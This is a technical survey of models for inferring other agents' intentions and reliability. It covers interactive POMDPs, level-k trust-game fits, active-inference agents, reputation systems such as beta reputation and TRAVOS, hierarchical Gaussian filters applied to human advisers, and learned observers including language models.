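The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning for an agent that can't see the true state of its surroundings. In a POMDP, the agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after each observation and uses them to choose its actions. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. In an I-POMDP, the hidden state also includes a model of the other agent, which covers that agent's preferences, abilities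 and beliefs.

Their example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The prize is worth 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100 and listening loses 1. A growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that looks only one step ahead will open a door once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. That takes two matching growls, which make it 97% sure. In the two-agent version, both agents face this choice, and whenever either one opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again. An agent that treats its neighbour as noise assumes the same small chance of a reset in every round. An I-POMDP agent can work out that the neighbour will listen at first and will probably open a door after hearing two matching growls. It can't hear what the neighbour hears, so it keeps probabilities for what the neighbour believes and listens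 for creaks that suggest the neighbour has opened a door.

The neighbour may be reasoning in the same way, so each agent's beliefs can include beliefs about the other's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit this nesting by defining agents in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits the other agent, a level-2 agent considers models up to level 1, and so on. An agent at any level can fail to predict one at a higher level.

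With M models at each level, solving the problem at level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Each of these is already hard to solve over a limited number of steps, and no algorithm can solve every case when the number of steps is unlimited. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the beliefs at each level by a sample of possibilities, which makes them easier to track but doesn't reduce the number of plans to compare. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that a rival method copes better with the number of plans, but the size of its beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

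The original framework also reintroduces the assumption that any type with beliefs and goals is rational. It gives zero probability to every action that isn't optimal for such a type, so an observer rules the type out after a single mistake. The observer can guard against this by adding simpler models in which actions have fixed probabilities. Researchers who fit I-POMDPs to people use the softmax rule instead, which lets every type make mistakes.

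### Levels of reasoning in the trust game

*Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) fitted a model of this kind to 195 pairs of people who played ten rounds of the trust game, in which the investor had $20 to draw on each round. A player's type is a guilt parameter, which measures how much the player dislikes coming out ahead. The value of an outcome is the player's own money minus guilt times any lead over the partner. At a guilt of 0.4, taking $30 and leaving the partner $10 is worth 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 22. Players don't know each other's guilt and infer it from the amounts they send each other.

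Players also differ in level, which is how deeply they simulate their partner's reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't simulate it, a level-1 player simulates a level-0 partner, and a level-2 player simulates a level-1 partner. The researchers chose the guilt and level that best explained each investor's decisions, and classed 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level-0 investors started with low offers and kept them low. The others started high and earned significantly more, and those at level 2 cut their offers near the end, when there was little future cooperation to protect.

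The average log-likelihood of an investor's ten choices was −11.92. Random choice among the model's five possible investments would give 10 × ln(1/5), or −16.1. The model therefore typically gave the investor's actual choice a probability of about 30%, compared with 20% for guessing. This modest improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers had picked each investor's guilt and level to make the log-likelihood as high as possible.

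Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, reanalysed the same games and found that the earlier fit depended on a shortcut under which level-0 investors learned nothing about their partners. Without that shortcut, the model would have predicted investors' choices worse than chance. The earlier model also predicted trustees' choices no better than chance. Hula and colleagues also proved that in this game a level-1 investor behaves just like a level-0 investor who does learn. The contrast between levels 0 and 1 in the earlier results may therefore separate people who learned from people who didn't, and be weak evidence of how deeply they reasoned.

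Their own version has three guilt types, and its players plan up to seven rounds beyond the current one, while players in the earlier model planned only two rounds ahead. It reached −11.7 for both investors and trustees. For each guilt type, its players add up the probabilities of the partner's actions under that type, much as the sum posterior does, so they never become certain of a partner's type.

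An estimated level can also depend as much on the partner as on the player. Xiang and colleagues classed healthy investors at lower levels when the trustee had borderline personality disorder, although the investors played anonymously. The same happened when trustees without the disorder matched those patients in socio-economic status. In Hula and colleagues' simulations, the most common mistake about planning was to class a far-sighted investor as short-sighted after a game with an impulsive trustee, because planning ahead brings no advantage against such a partner. The partner's influence makes estimates harder to interpret in later studies that use the model to compare groups of people. For example, *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports that adults who had taken part in an early childhood programme planned further ahead as investors.

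The simulations also show that a trustee can deceive an investor whose list includes the trustee's guilt type. A trustee with a guilt of 0.4 begins by returning more than a fair share. A level-0 investor concludes that this trustee has the highest guilt, and believes it until almost the end of the game while the trustee keeps more and more. The investor is wrong about how a moderately selfish person behaves when he knows that someone is judging him. A level-2 investor who plans equally far ahead grows suspicious and cuts its offers sooner. But for almost the whole game, a level-2 investor who plans only two rounds ahead loses out to a level-1 trustee who plans seven ahead.

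In all these models, a player assumes that its partner reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) keeps that assumption but describes an alternative in which a player assigns a probability to each level below its own. The player would then also have to infer the partner's depth of reasoning from the same ten rounds, and it still could not suspect that the partner reasons more deeply than it does.

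## Active inference: track a partner's intentions and one's confidence in the model

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience. An active-inference agent treats its partner's intentions as some of the hidden states it must infer, much as in an interactive POMDP. The framework also gives the agent an explicit reward for gaining information, and a separate quantity for how firmly it should act on its beliefs.

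### The agent's model and beliefs

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to lend money to an acquaintance, who may be reliable or unreliable. The agent's model is a set of probability tables, which researchers label with letters. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In this example, a reliable borrower repays 95% of loans and an unreliable one 50%. Table B gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another, which can depend on what the agent does. For example, refusing a loan might turn a friendly acquaintance hostile. Table C holds the agent's preferences, and table D holds its beliefs before any observation.

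Any Bayesian observer needs something like A, B and D. C is unusual because it expresses preferences as a probability distribution over observations, with the highest probability on what the agent most wants to see. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, use the softmax rule to turn a game's payoffs into such a distribution. The logarithm of the probability in C then equals the payoff plus a constant.

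After an observation o, the agent looks for the belief q about the hidden state s that has the lowest variational free energy:

F(q) = Σ q(s) × ln( q(s) ÷ P(o, s) ) = D( q ‖ P(s | o) ) − ln P(o)

P(o, s) is the model's joint probability of the observation and the hidden state. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief q and the posterior from Bayes' rule, so it is zero when the two are the same. The last term, −ln P(o), is the surprise, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model.

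Suppose the agent starts with a 50% belief that the borrower is reliable, and the borrower fails to repay. If the agent keeps that belief, the free energy is 1.84. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "reliable" to 9% and the free energy to 1.29, the lowest possible value. With only two hidden states, the agent can use Bayes' rule directly. In a large model that may take too much computation, so the agent instead searches a simpler family of beliefs for the one with the lowest free energy.

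Wei (2024) points out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the search finds the exact posterior if that family includes it. Perception is then ordinary Bayesian updating. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), which compares active inference with microeconomic theories of choice, assumes exact updating from the start. An active-inference agent therefore has the problem that Berk identified. If all its hypotheses are false, its belief still tends to settle on the one closest to the data.

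### Scoring plans and committing to them

The larger difference lies in how the agent chooses what to do. It gives each plan π an expected free energy and prefers plans with a low score. In its most common form, the score for one step is

G(π) = − Σ Q(o | π) × ln C(o) − I(π)

Q(o | π) is the probability of observation o if the agent follows plan π, and C(o) is the probability of o in the preference table. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. I(π) is the expected information gain, or how far the agent expects the next observation to move its belief about the hidden state. The score of a longer plan is the sum of the scores of its steps.

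Suppose that on preferences alone, lending scores 0.1 worse than refusing, because the agent might lose its money. The agent learns nothing about the borrower by refusing. When it thinks the borrower is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, lending has an expected information gain of 0.142, which outweighs the 0.1, so the agent prefers to lend. Once it is 99% sure that the borrower is reliable, the expected gain falls to 0.008. If its preferences were stronger, with a difference in C of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the agent would refuse at even odds.

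The agent then chooses among the plans by the softmax rule, with −G(π) as the value of each plan. The policy precision γ takes the place of the rationality parameter β and sets how confidently the agent commits to its best-scoring plan. Two agents can therefore hold the same belief about a borrower but act on it with different confidence. In many models the agent also revises γ over time.

### How this differs from Bayesian planning

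A Bayesian planner such as HBA also values information, but only because it leads to better decisions, so it needs no separate reward for learning.

Wei explains how the two approaches are related. The common form of expected free energy scores a fixed sequence of actions and does not account for the agent updating its beliefs along the way. A planner that scored actions this way, with no reward for information, would learn too little. Wei proves that adding this reward narrows the gap between such a planner and the best possible Bayesian one. But the reward can also distract an agent from its goals. For example, a lender might keep testing a borrower after deciding never to deal with him again.

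*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes a version of active inference in which the agent plans by considering the beliefs it would hold after each possible observation, as a full Bayesian planner does. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) predicts that this version will do much better than the standard one on most reward-maximisation tasks. It also shows that if the agent knows how its surroundings change and has extremely sharp preferences, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward.

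According to *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), minimising expected free energy matches seeking the most information, the standard Bayesian policy, only when the agent's posterior is exact and its plan fully determines what it will observe. Otherwise, the agent also favours observations it can predict.

### Separate beliefs about each agent

For games with several players, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the agent a separate belief about each opponent rather than one joint belief about all of them. Each belief represents how inclined that opponent is to cooperate or defect. The agent doesn't know its opponents' payoffs. It assumes that they always play the move they intended, so the likelihood matrix A maps each inclination directly to an action. Mahadew and Shock drop that assumption in their noisy prisoner's dilemma.

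In one simulation, two such agents played 500 rounds of Chicken, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. One agent settled on defecting and the other on cooperating. The researchers then changed the payoffs to those of the Stag Hunt, in which both do best if both cooperate but a lone cooperator does worst. The former defector began to cooperate because it believed it was facing a cooperator. Its partner, used to facing a defector, began to defect. Each had treated the other's play in the old game as a lasting inclination. After a period of confusion, both agents in this run came to cooperate most of the time.

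The same carry-over could help a group. With three players, everyone cooperated in all 50 simulations of a Stag Hunt that needed only two hunters, and nobody cooperated in the 50 that needed all three. Starting the group on the easier version and then switching to the harder one led it towards cooperation, because the players had come to expect it from one another.

Pitliya, Catal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, represent more of the other agent's point of view. The planning agent keeps beliefs about its own state, the world, the other agent's state, and what the other agent believes about the world, so it can know something that it thinks the other doesn't. To plan, it predicts what the other agent will do given those beliefs, works out its own options in response, and considers what each agent would then observe. It scores these possible futures and carries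 the scores back to choose what to do now.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this in two tasks on a grid of nine squares. In the first, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places. When neither had theory of mind, both took the shortest route through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one could model the other, it predicted the other's route and went round. In the second task, both agents knew about the same apple. The agent with theory of mind expected the other to take it, so it searched elsewhere and found another apple.

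Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated simulations, so these runs illustrate the method but don't show how often it works. The planning agent also knew the other's goals, and the other agent had no theory of mind. If both had had theory of mind, each might have expected the other to take the centre.

### Movements that signal a goal

An agent can also make its own intentions easier to infer. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates two agents in a maze who succeed only if both press the red button or both press the blue one. Each agent keeps a belief about which button each of them will press and updates it based on the other's position.

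In one version, only the leader knows which colour is right. The leader can reach the red button in three moves through the middle of the maze, but this route doesn't show where it is heading until the last move. A five-move route round the edge makes sense only for the red button, so it reveals the goal early. Over 100 repetitions, leaders usually began with the longer route and changed to the shorter one as the followers became more certain. Without the information term in its score, the leader took the longer route less often, and the pair's success rate rose more slowly.

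The leader helps the follower by informing it, because this reduces uncertainty in the leader's own model. That model represents one joint goal covering both agents' buttons, and the leader starts out sure which button it should press itself but unsure which one the follower will press. In a second control simulation, Maisto and colleagues stopped the agents from inferring goals from positions, and performance fell sharply. They studied only cooperative tasks, in which neither agent could gain by taking a conspicuous route to mislead the other.

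### Modelling the partner on oneself

An agent that knows little about a partner can start by assuming that the partner is built the same way it is. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The observer's model of its partner has the same structure as its model of itself, but with unknown parameters. These parameters describe how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to the observer's last move, how consistently it chooses the better action, and how much it cares about the observer's payoff. The observer keeps many candidate settings of these parameters and reweights them by Bayes' rule after each move. While the candidates disagree, it relies more on a default forecast based on the partner's payoffs.

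A separate parameter, λ, sets how much the observer itself cares about its partner:

G(a) = (1 − λ) × G_self(a) + λ × G_other(a)

If the observer takes action a, G_self is the negative of its own expected payoff and G_other is the negative of its partner's. An observer that is learning about its partner is also rewarded for information about how much the partner cares. At λ = 0 the observer cares only about its own payoff, and at λ = 1 only about its partner's.

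Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, each playing a copy of itself in 25 games of 100 rounds. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example with the trigger type.

| Agent | Infers partner's parameters | λ | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | no | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Prediction only | yes | 0 | 0% | 96% |
| Empathic | yes | 0.6 | 95% | 0% |

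Better prediction alone did not produce mutual cooperation. When an empathic agent met either of the others, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 points less per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the empathic agent still cooperated, even though its forecasts were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.001.

The payoffs explain most of this. If the agents look only one round ahead, as they did in these comparisons, defecting earns the agent more whatever it predicts. Suppose it expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. Leaving aside the value of information, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is 5λ − 1 − p. This is negative for every p when λ is below 0.2 and positive for every p when λ is above 0.4, so at λ = 0.6 no forecast could have made the agent defect.

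Prediction mattered more near the threshold. When both agents had a λ of 0.4, mutual cooperation rose from 28.5% of rounds without inference to 53.0% with it. At a λ of 0.5, the rate was 82.9% with or without inference. Planning further ahead also increased cooperation against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. An agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated with it 47.0% of the time when planning one round ahead and 94.7% when planning two. The main comparison therefore shows that prediction doesn't produce cooperation in selfish agents that look one round ahead. A selfish agent that plans further can have good reason to cooperate, like the observer facing the trigger type.

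Albarracin and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet built, a version in which λ depends on how much the partner seems to care, so that an exploited agent could withdraw its concern. The agent would then have to judge the partner's concern correctly, which their model makes difficult. In the formula for the partner's behaviour, raising the partner's concern by 0.1 has exactly the same effect as raising its general inclination to cooperate by 0.5. The agent can't tell from the partner's moves which of the two is responsible, so it has to rely on its prior.

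### A separate confidence in each partner

*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) separates what an agent believes about a partner from how confidently it acts on that belief. The agent plays a version of the trust game with four partners, meeting one each round and investing 0 to 5 points from an endowment of 10. It gains half a point for each point invested if the partner cooperates, and loses the investment if the partner defects.

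Each partner has a hidden type and a hidden stance towards the agent, which together determine how often it cooperates:

| Type | Trusting | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Reciprocator | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Exploiter | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| Random | 60% | 50% | 35% |

Investing pays on average only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. High investments tend to make a partner more trusting and low ones to make it hostile. A partner becomes hostile faster than it recovers.

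The agent keeps a separate model of each partner, with a separate confidence. After each response, before updating its belief, it calculates the probability p that it had given to that response. Its confidence in that partner's model then changes according to

φ = α × ln( p ÷ 0.5 )

The gain α sets how strongly confidence reacts. Confidence rises if the agent's forecast was better than a coin toss and falls if it was worse. If the agent gave the partner's actual response a probability of 95%, φ is 0.64α. If it gave that response only 5%, φ is −2.3α, so one such surprise outweighs three such successes. Confidence then sets the policy precision for dealing with that partner, between half and twice its normal value.

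A partner who reliably defects therefore earns as much confidence as one who reliably cooperates. In 30 simulations of 200 rounds, precision had a correlation of −0.660 with surprise at the partner's responses (95% interval −0.766 to −0.492) and only 0.094 with payoff (−0.112 to 0.291). Each correlation controls for the other signal and for the number of meetings. A link with surprise is expected because surprise drives the confidence measure, but Shah and Pashea wanted to see whether it would survive when the agent chose its own partners and investments. The correlation with surprise was weaker, at −0.454, when the agent pooled the evidence from all four partners into a single confidence.

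To test the effect of confidence, Shah and Pashea ran a version in which the agent tracked its confidence but precision stayed fixed. The agent's choices were more concentrated with the full mechanism. Out of 5,184 possible combinations of partner and four-round plan, the spread of its choices was equivalent to about 980 equally likely combinations, compared with about 2,100 when precision was fixed. Its choice of partner hardly changed. It chose the exploiter in 24.4% of rounds with the full mechanism and 22.6% without any confidence tracking, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

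The extra commitment brought little or no profit. The agent averaged 2,003 points with the full mechanism and 1,967 with fixed precision, and the interval for the difference included zero. An agent that never invested would have earned 2,000.

### When a partner turns hostile

In the betrayal test, one partner began as an exploiter with a trusting stance and turned hostile at round 31 of 120, when its cooperation rate fell from 70% to 10%. The agent received no warning and carried forward the confidence it had built up. Shah and Pashea conclude that confidence earned before a relationship changes can keep influencing behaviour afterwards. This confidence is designed to change gradually, responds to a partner only when the agent meets that partner, and includes no check for whether it is out of date.

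The results don't show that this lag did much harm. Over the whole test, the agent that used confidence earned 58 points more than one that didn't, and it correctly identified both type and stance more often, by 15.8 percentage points. Shah and Pashea attribute its better accuracy to the meetings it chose, since confidence doesn't change how it updates beliefs. These averages include the 30 rounds before the betrayal, so they can't show what happened just after it.

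The test was also fairly mild. If the agent had divided the first 30 rounds evenly among its partners, it would have met this one only seven or eight times before the change. Its model already gave a trusting partner a 40% chance of turning hostile in any round where the agent invested nothing. A hostile exploiter is also easier to predict than a trusting partner. For an agent that knows the true rates, average surprise is 0.61 before the change and 0.33 after it, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Confidence should fall while the agent still expects cooperation, but it can rise above its earlier level once the agent has recognised the hostility.

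In a harder version, the partner switched from a trusting cooperator to a hostile exploiter at round 81 of 200. The agent that started with high confidence and reacted strongly to evidence did best, with 2,286 points, while the one that started with low confidence and reacted weakly earned 2,166. Stronger reactions to evidence always produced larger swings in confidence, but they didn't steadily increase the payoff.

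In another set of simulations, the partner became a trusting cooperator again at round 121. An agent without a measure of confidence chose this partner in 58.6% of the remaining rounds, and the standard agent, which has such a measure, did so in 58.4%. The agent with high initial confidence and a high gain returned to the partner most quickly, but it was the only one whose payoff stayed below its pre-betrayal level.

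### The case for active inference

An active-inference agent has a reason to investigate a partner even when it plans only a step or two ahead. Albarracin and colleagues argue that the framework uses a common unit to measure the agent's own preferences, its concern for the partner and the value of information. They acknowledge that another Bayesian agent could make the same trade-offs, but its designer would have to add the separate terms by hand.

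The agent can also hold a belief without committing to it. An observer with Shah and Pashea's measure would still become nearly certain that the clumsy but friendly partner from the first example was hostile. But the hostile type defects in half of all rounds, so forecasts based on it are no better than a coin toss. Once the observer settled on that type, φ would be about zero after every move and confidence would stay close to normal. Unlike the posterior, this measure compares the observer's forecasts with an outside standard, but the observer could not learn from it that the partner meant well.

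Both 2026 studies tested their agents only with simulated partners. Shah and Pashea's partners followed a script, and their agent used the true table of cooperation rates. The agent's model therefore didn't include the betrayal but was otherwise correct about the rules. In Albarracin and colleagues' study, the partners were agents of the same design or followed simple fixed strategies. People may respond to things that neither model includes.

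Modelling a partner on oneself works less well when the partner follows a different kind of rule. Suppose a partner forgives a single defection but punishes two in a row. Albarracin and colleagues' observer assumes that a partner can respond only to the observer's last move, so it would see some defections punished and others forgiven, and could mistake a strict rule for inconsistency. Its check on its own reliability might not help, because it measures how closely the candidate settings agree, and they can all be wrong in the same way.

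## Judge trustworthiness from past conduct or from learned patterns

An observer with good records may not need a theory of another agent's mind. A shop that gives credit can count how many earlier bills a customer paid. A bank with records of a million loans can learn which early signs usually come before a default. Both predict future conduct from past conduct, without modeling the customer's goals, beliefs or depth of reasoning. They still need a generative model of how the records arise, and its assumptions are easier to overlook than those of a theory of mind.

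### Counting promises

Suppose a partner keeps each promise with a fixed probability θ, independently of the others, and the observer starts by treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the partner has kept k promises and broken b, the likelihood of θ is θ^k × (1 − θ)^b. The posterior is proportional to this, and statisticians call it a beta distribution. The probability that the partner keeps the next promise is the average of θ under the posterior:

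P(next kept) = ∫ θ^(k+1) × (1 − θ)^b dθ ÷ ∫ θ^k × (1 − θ)^b dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Over that range, the integral of θ^m × (1 − θ)^n is m! × n! ÷ (m + n + 1)!, so nearly everything cancels:

P(next kept) = (k + 1) ÷ (k + b + 2)

The prior has the same effect as one imaginary promise kept and one broken, so a stranger scores 0.5. Someone who has kept eight promises and broken two scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

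*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this estimate for online markets, where buyers and sellers rarely know each other and going to court can cost more than the goods. The estimate allows partial credit, so a half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to each count.

The estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents that provide services to one another, adds a measure of confidence. This is the posterior probability that θ lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With eight promises kept, two broken and a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 58%. With 80 kept and 20 broken, the estimate is 0.79 and confidence is about 99%. If confidence is too low, the agent asks others about their experience with the partner.

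### Relying on other people's reports

The simplest way to use such reports is to add everyone's counts together. Teacy and his co-authors point out that this is correct only if the partner treats everyone alike and the reporters tell the truth.

Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to reports from people with weaker reputations. If a reporter with eight good marks and no bad ones says that a seller kept eight promises and broke two, their formula counts the report as 3.2 kept and 0.8 broken. This lowers the estimated chance that the seller will keep a promise from 0.75 to 0.70. A report from someone with no reputation gets no weight. In the marketplace they describe, a central office weights each trader's reports by that trader's own reputation, so it assumes that reliable sellers also report reliably.

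A TRAVOS agent instead compares a reporter's past reports with what happened afterwards. It divides the possible estimates into five equal bands. If a reporter estimates a partner's success rate at 0.7, the agent looks up the results of its own dealings after that reporter's earlier estimates between 0.6 and 0.8. It calculates the probability that the true success rate in those dealings lies in the same band. The lower this probability, the closer the agent moves the new estimate to one that carries no information about the partner.

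If seven of ten such dealings went well, the probability is 54%. If the new report then lists 700 promises kept and 300 broken, the agent counts it as only about 5.8 kept and 3.4 broken. This adjustment stops a reporter from gaining influence just by claiming a lot of experience.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1, with 20 sources of reports. They compared it with a version of the beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the average. When half or all of the sources lied, the TRAVOS agent's average error was never higher than the beta system's, and it fell as the agent gained experience of the sources. When all 20 sources lied, both systems did worse than an observer who rated every provider 0.5. When all the sources were merely noisy, the beta system did slightly better until the TRAVOS agent had dealt with each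 source about ten times.

The liars in these simulations reported one minus the true estimate. An observer who understood this could have reversed their reports to recover the true estimates. The TRAVOS agent only learns to ignore the reports, because it measures how accurate a source is but doesn't model why the source is inaccurate.

### Reliability that depends on time and stakes

The counting formula assumes that one θ applies to every promise, so it treats repaying a coffee and repaying a house deposit as draws from the same process. After a partner keeps fifty small promises, the estimate is 51 ÷ 52, or 0.98. If the partner then breaks one large promise, the estimate falls only to 51 ÷ 53, or 0.96.

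Fraudsters have exploited this. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The sale failed only because the buyer became suspicious just before it went through.

An observer can change the count in several ways. The table applies some of them to the fifty small promises and the large betrayal.

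| How the observer counts | Before the betrayal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Every promise counts equally | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Each new promise cuts the weight of older ones by 10% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| A small promise counts for a hundredth of a large one | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Large promises have their own separate count | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Jøsang and Ismail suggest both fading old evidence and weighting each transaction by its value. Teacy and colleagues recommend separate counts for different kinds of obligation. Separate counts prevent false confidence, but the observer then learns nothing about large promises from small ones. Kept small promises are good evidence about large ones if the partner is conscientious, but they may be no evidence at all if he is building up a reputation to exploit. To weight them correctly, the observer therefore needs some view of the partner's motives, which counting was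 meant to make unnecessary.

Fading has a drawback too, because it limits how much a good record can raise the estimate. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of a partner who succeeds five times and then fails once. An ordinary count puts the chance of another success at 75%. If each new outcome halves the weight of earlier ones, the chance is just under 50%. If each new outcome cuts that weight by 10% instead, all outcomes together never count for more than ten, so the estimate can't rise above 92% even for a partner who has never failed.

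How much an observer should forget of a partner's past conduct depends on how often the partner changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled a partner with four hidden states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. When the partner was more likely to change state than to stay in the same one, the observer did best by forgetting almost nothing, because recent outcomes did little to predict the next. When the partner usually stayed in its state, some forgetting helped. For very stable partners, the error became highly sensitive to the rate of forgetting, and for a partner that never changed, forgetting nothing was best. The observer has to choose a rate without being told how stable its partner is.

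### Learning how fast an adviser changes

The hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF) estimates both an adviser's reliability and how quickly it is changing. In the three-level form, the lowest level records whether each piece of advice was accurate, the second estimates the adviser's current tendency to give accurate advice, and the third estimates volatility, or how quickly that tendency is changing.

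After each piece of advice, the observer updates its estimate μ of the adviser's tendency as follows:

new μ = μ + δ ÷ π, where π = 1 ÷ (s + v) + m × (1 − m)

The predicted accuracy m is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−μ)). The prediction error δ is 1 − m if the advice was right and −m if it was wrong. The observer's earlier uncertainty about μ is s. The amount of change it expects since the last round is v, which rises with estimated volatility. If μ then moves more than expected, the observer also raises its estimate of volatility.

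Suppose the observer expects an adviser to be right 88% of the time, with s at 0.2, and the adviser is then wrong. If the adviser has seemed steady, with v at 0.05, the expected accuracy falls to 86%. If he has seemed changeable, with v at 2, it falls to 60%. An observer with a fixed rate of forgetting would react the same way to both.

*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people learn like this. In each of 16 pairs of men, one bet on blue or green for 192 rounds while the other advised him. The player saw a pie chart of the true odds, which gave one colour a 55, 65 or 75% chance. The adviser received a tip that was right 80% of the time, and held up a coloured card as his advice.

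The player wanted the highest score possible. The adviser earned a larger bonus if the player's final score fell between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if it was between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help at first, to mislead once the score reached 35, and to help again if it passed 50. The player knew that the adviser's intentions might change, but not when or why.

The researchers compared 12 models of the players' bets. The best was a three-level filter in which players combined the advice with the pie chart and followed their beliefs more consistently when the adviser seemed stable. The probability that this model was more common among such players than any other model tested (its exceedance probability) was above 0.99. It performed clearly better than a filter in which volatility stayed fixed and a learning rule with a fixed learning rate.

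Nine advisers changed strategy with their incentives, four helped throughout and three gave nearly useless advice from the start. Players' bets were right 73% of the time and the advice was right 74% of the time, so players who followed every card would have done about as well if the advisers had behaved the same way. The advisers might have behaved differently, since an adviser has more to gain by misleading a player who trusts every card.

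In a control task, the researchers blindfolded the adviser, who drew cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck he used. They were right in 64% of rounds, slightly below the 65% they would have achieved by always betting on the colour the pie chart favoured. The three-level filter still fitted best, but the link between volatility and the consistency of players' bets disappeared. Diaconescu and colleagues take the contrast with the main task as evidence that people treat intentional advice differently. This evidence is at most suggestive, because there were only 16 players and the decks behaved differently from human advisers.

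In *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026) looked for the same calculation in the brain. They showed 43 volunteers recordings of advisers from the earlier game while measuring electrical activity at the scalp with EEG. The advice was steadily helpful for the first 34 of the 170 rounds, the adviser's intentions shifted during the next 102, and the advice was helpful again for the last 34.

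In the filter, an observer has to register that advice was wrong before revising its estimate of volatility. Brain activity followed this order: activity linked to the error about the advice peaked 445 milliseconds after the outcome appeared, and activity linked to the error about volatility peaked at 535. But a signal linked to confidence in the volatility estimate appeared at about 320 milliseconds, earlier than predicted, and the researchers found no signal across the group for confidence in the adviser.

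Brain responses in the final helpful phase also didn't differ significantly from those in the shifting phase. Charlton and colleagues suggest that people still saw the adviser as changeable, perhaps because the last phase was short. In the best-fitting version of the filter, estimated volatility drifts towards each person's own baseline whatever the adviser does.

They acknowledge that the experiment couldn't fully separate volatility from ordinary noise. An honest adviser whose tips are right 80% of the time will still be wrong in both of two given successive rounds 4% of the time. An observer will learn too fast if they mistake such runs for changes in the adviser's intentions, and too slowly if they mistake real changes for noise. The filter also assumes that the adviser's tendency drifts randomly. A player who knew about the bonuses could have expected misleading advice once the score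 reached 35, but the filter responds only after the bad advice arrives.

### Observers trained on many agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on a whole population of simulated agents moving around small grids, whereas a counter or a filter learns about one partner at a time. One part of the network summarised an agent's past episodes, a second summarised its behaviour so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what it would do next. The network had no built-in planning rule or list of agent types.

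In the simplest case, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, and the network's predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian observer. In another case, an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, and the network learned to predict that the agent would head for the object's old location, as a person with a false belief would.

Such a network learns its prior from the training population. Suppose its designers train it only on partners who keep either 99% or 1% of their promises, in equal numbers. After a partner keeps one promise, the best prediction is a 98% chance that they will keep the next. This method works very well for those partners and is much faster than counting.

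Suppose the network meets a partner who keeps 60% of his promises. If he has kept six out of ten so far, a network that has learned its training population perfectly will put the odds that he is one of the reliable partners at 9,801 to 1, and predict a 99% chance that he keeps the next promise. The counting formula gives 58%. The observer who judged the clumsy friend hostile made the same error, although here the network learned the two types from training instead of having them written down for it. A real network might respond differently to an unfamiliar partner, but nothing in its training would have taught it to predict 60%.

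### Language models as judges of a partner

Language models are also learned observers, although they are trained for far more than judging partners. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that researchers can treat them as Bayesian. Given the rules of a game and the moves so far, a model can assign probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies, and these probabilities work much like a posterior. The argument draws on earlier evidence that language models learn in an approximately Bayesian way in repeated, unchanging settings. It also assumes that the model never gives zero probability to something that can happen.

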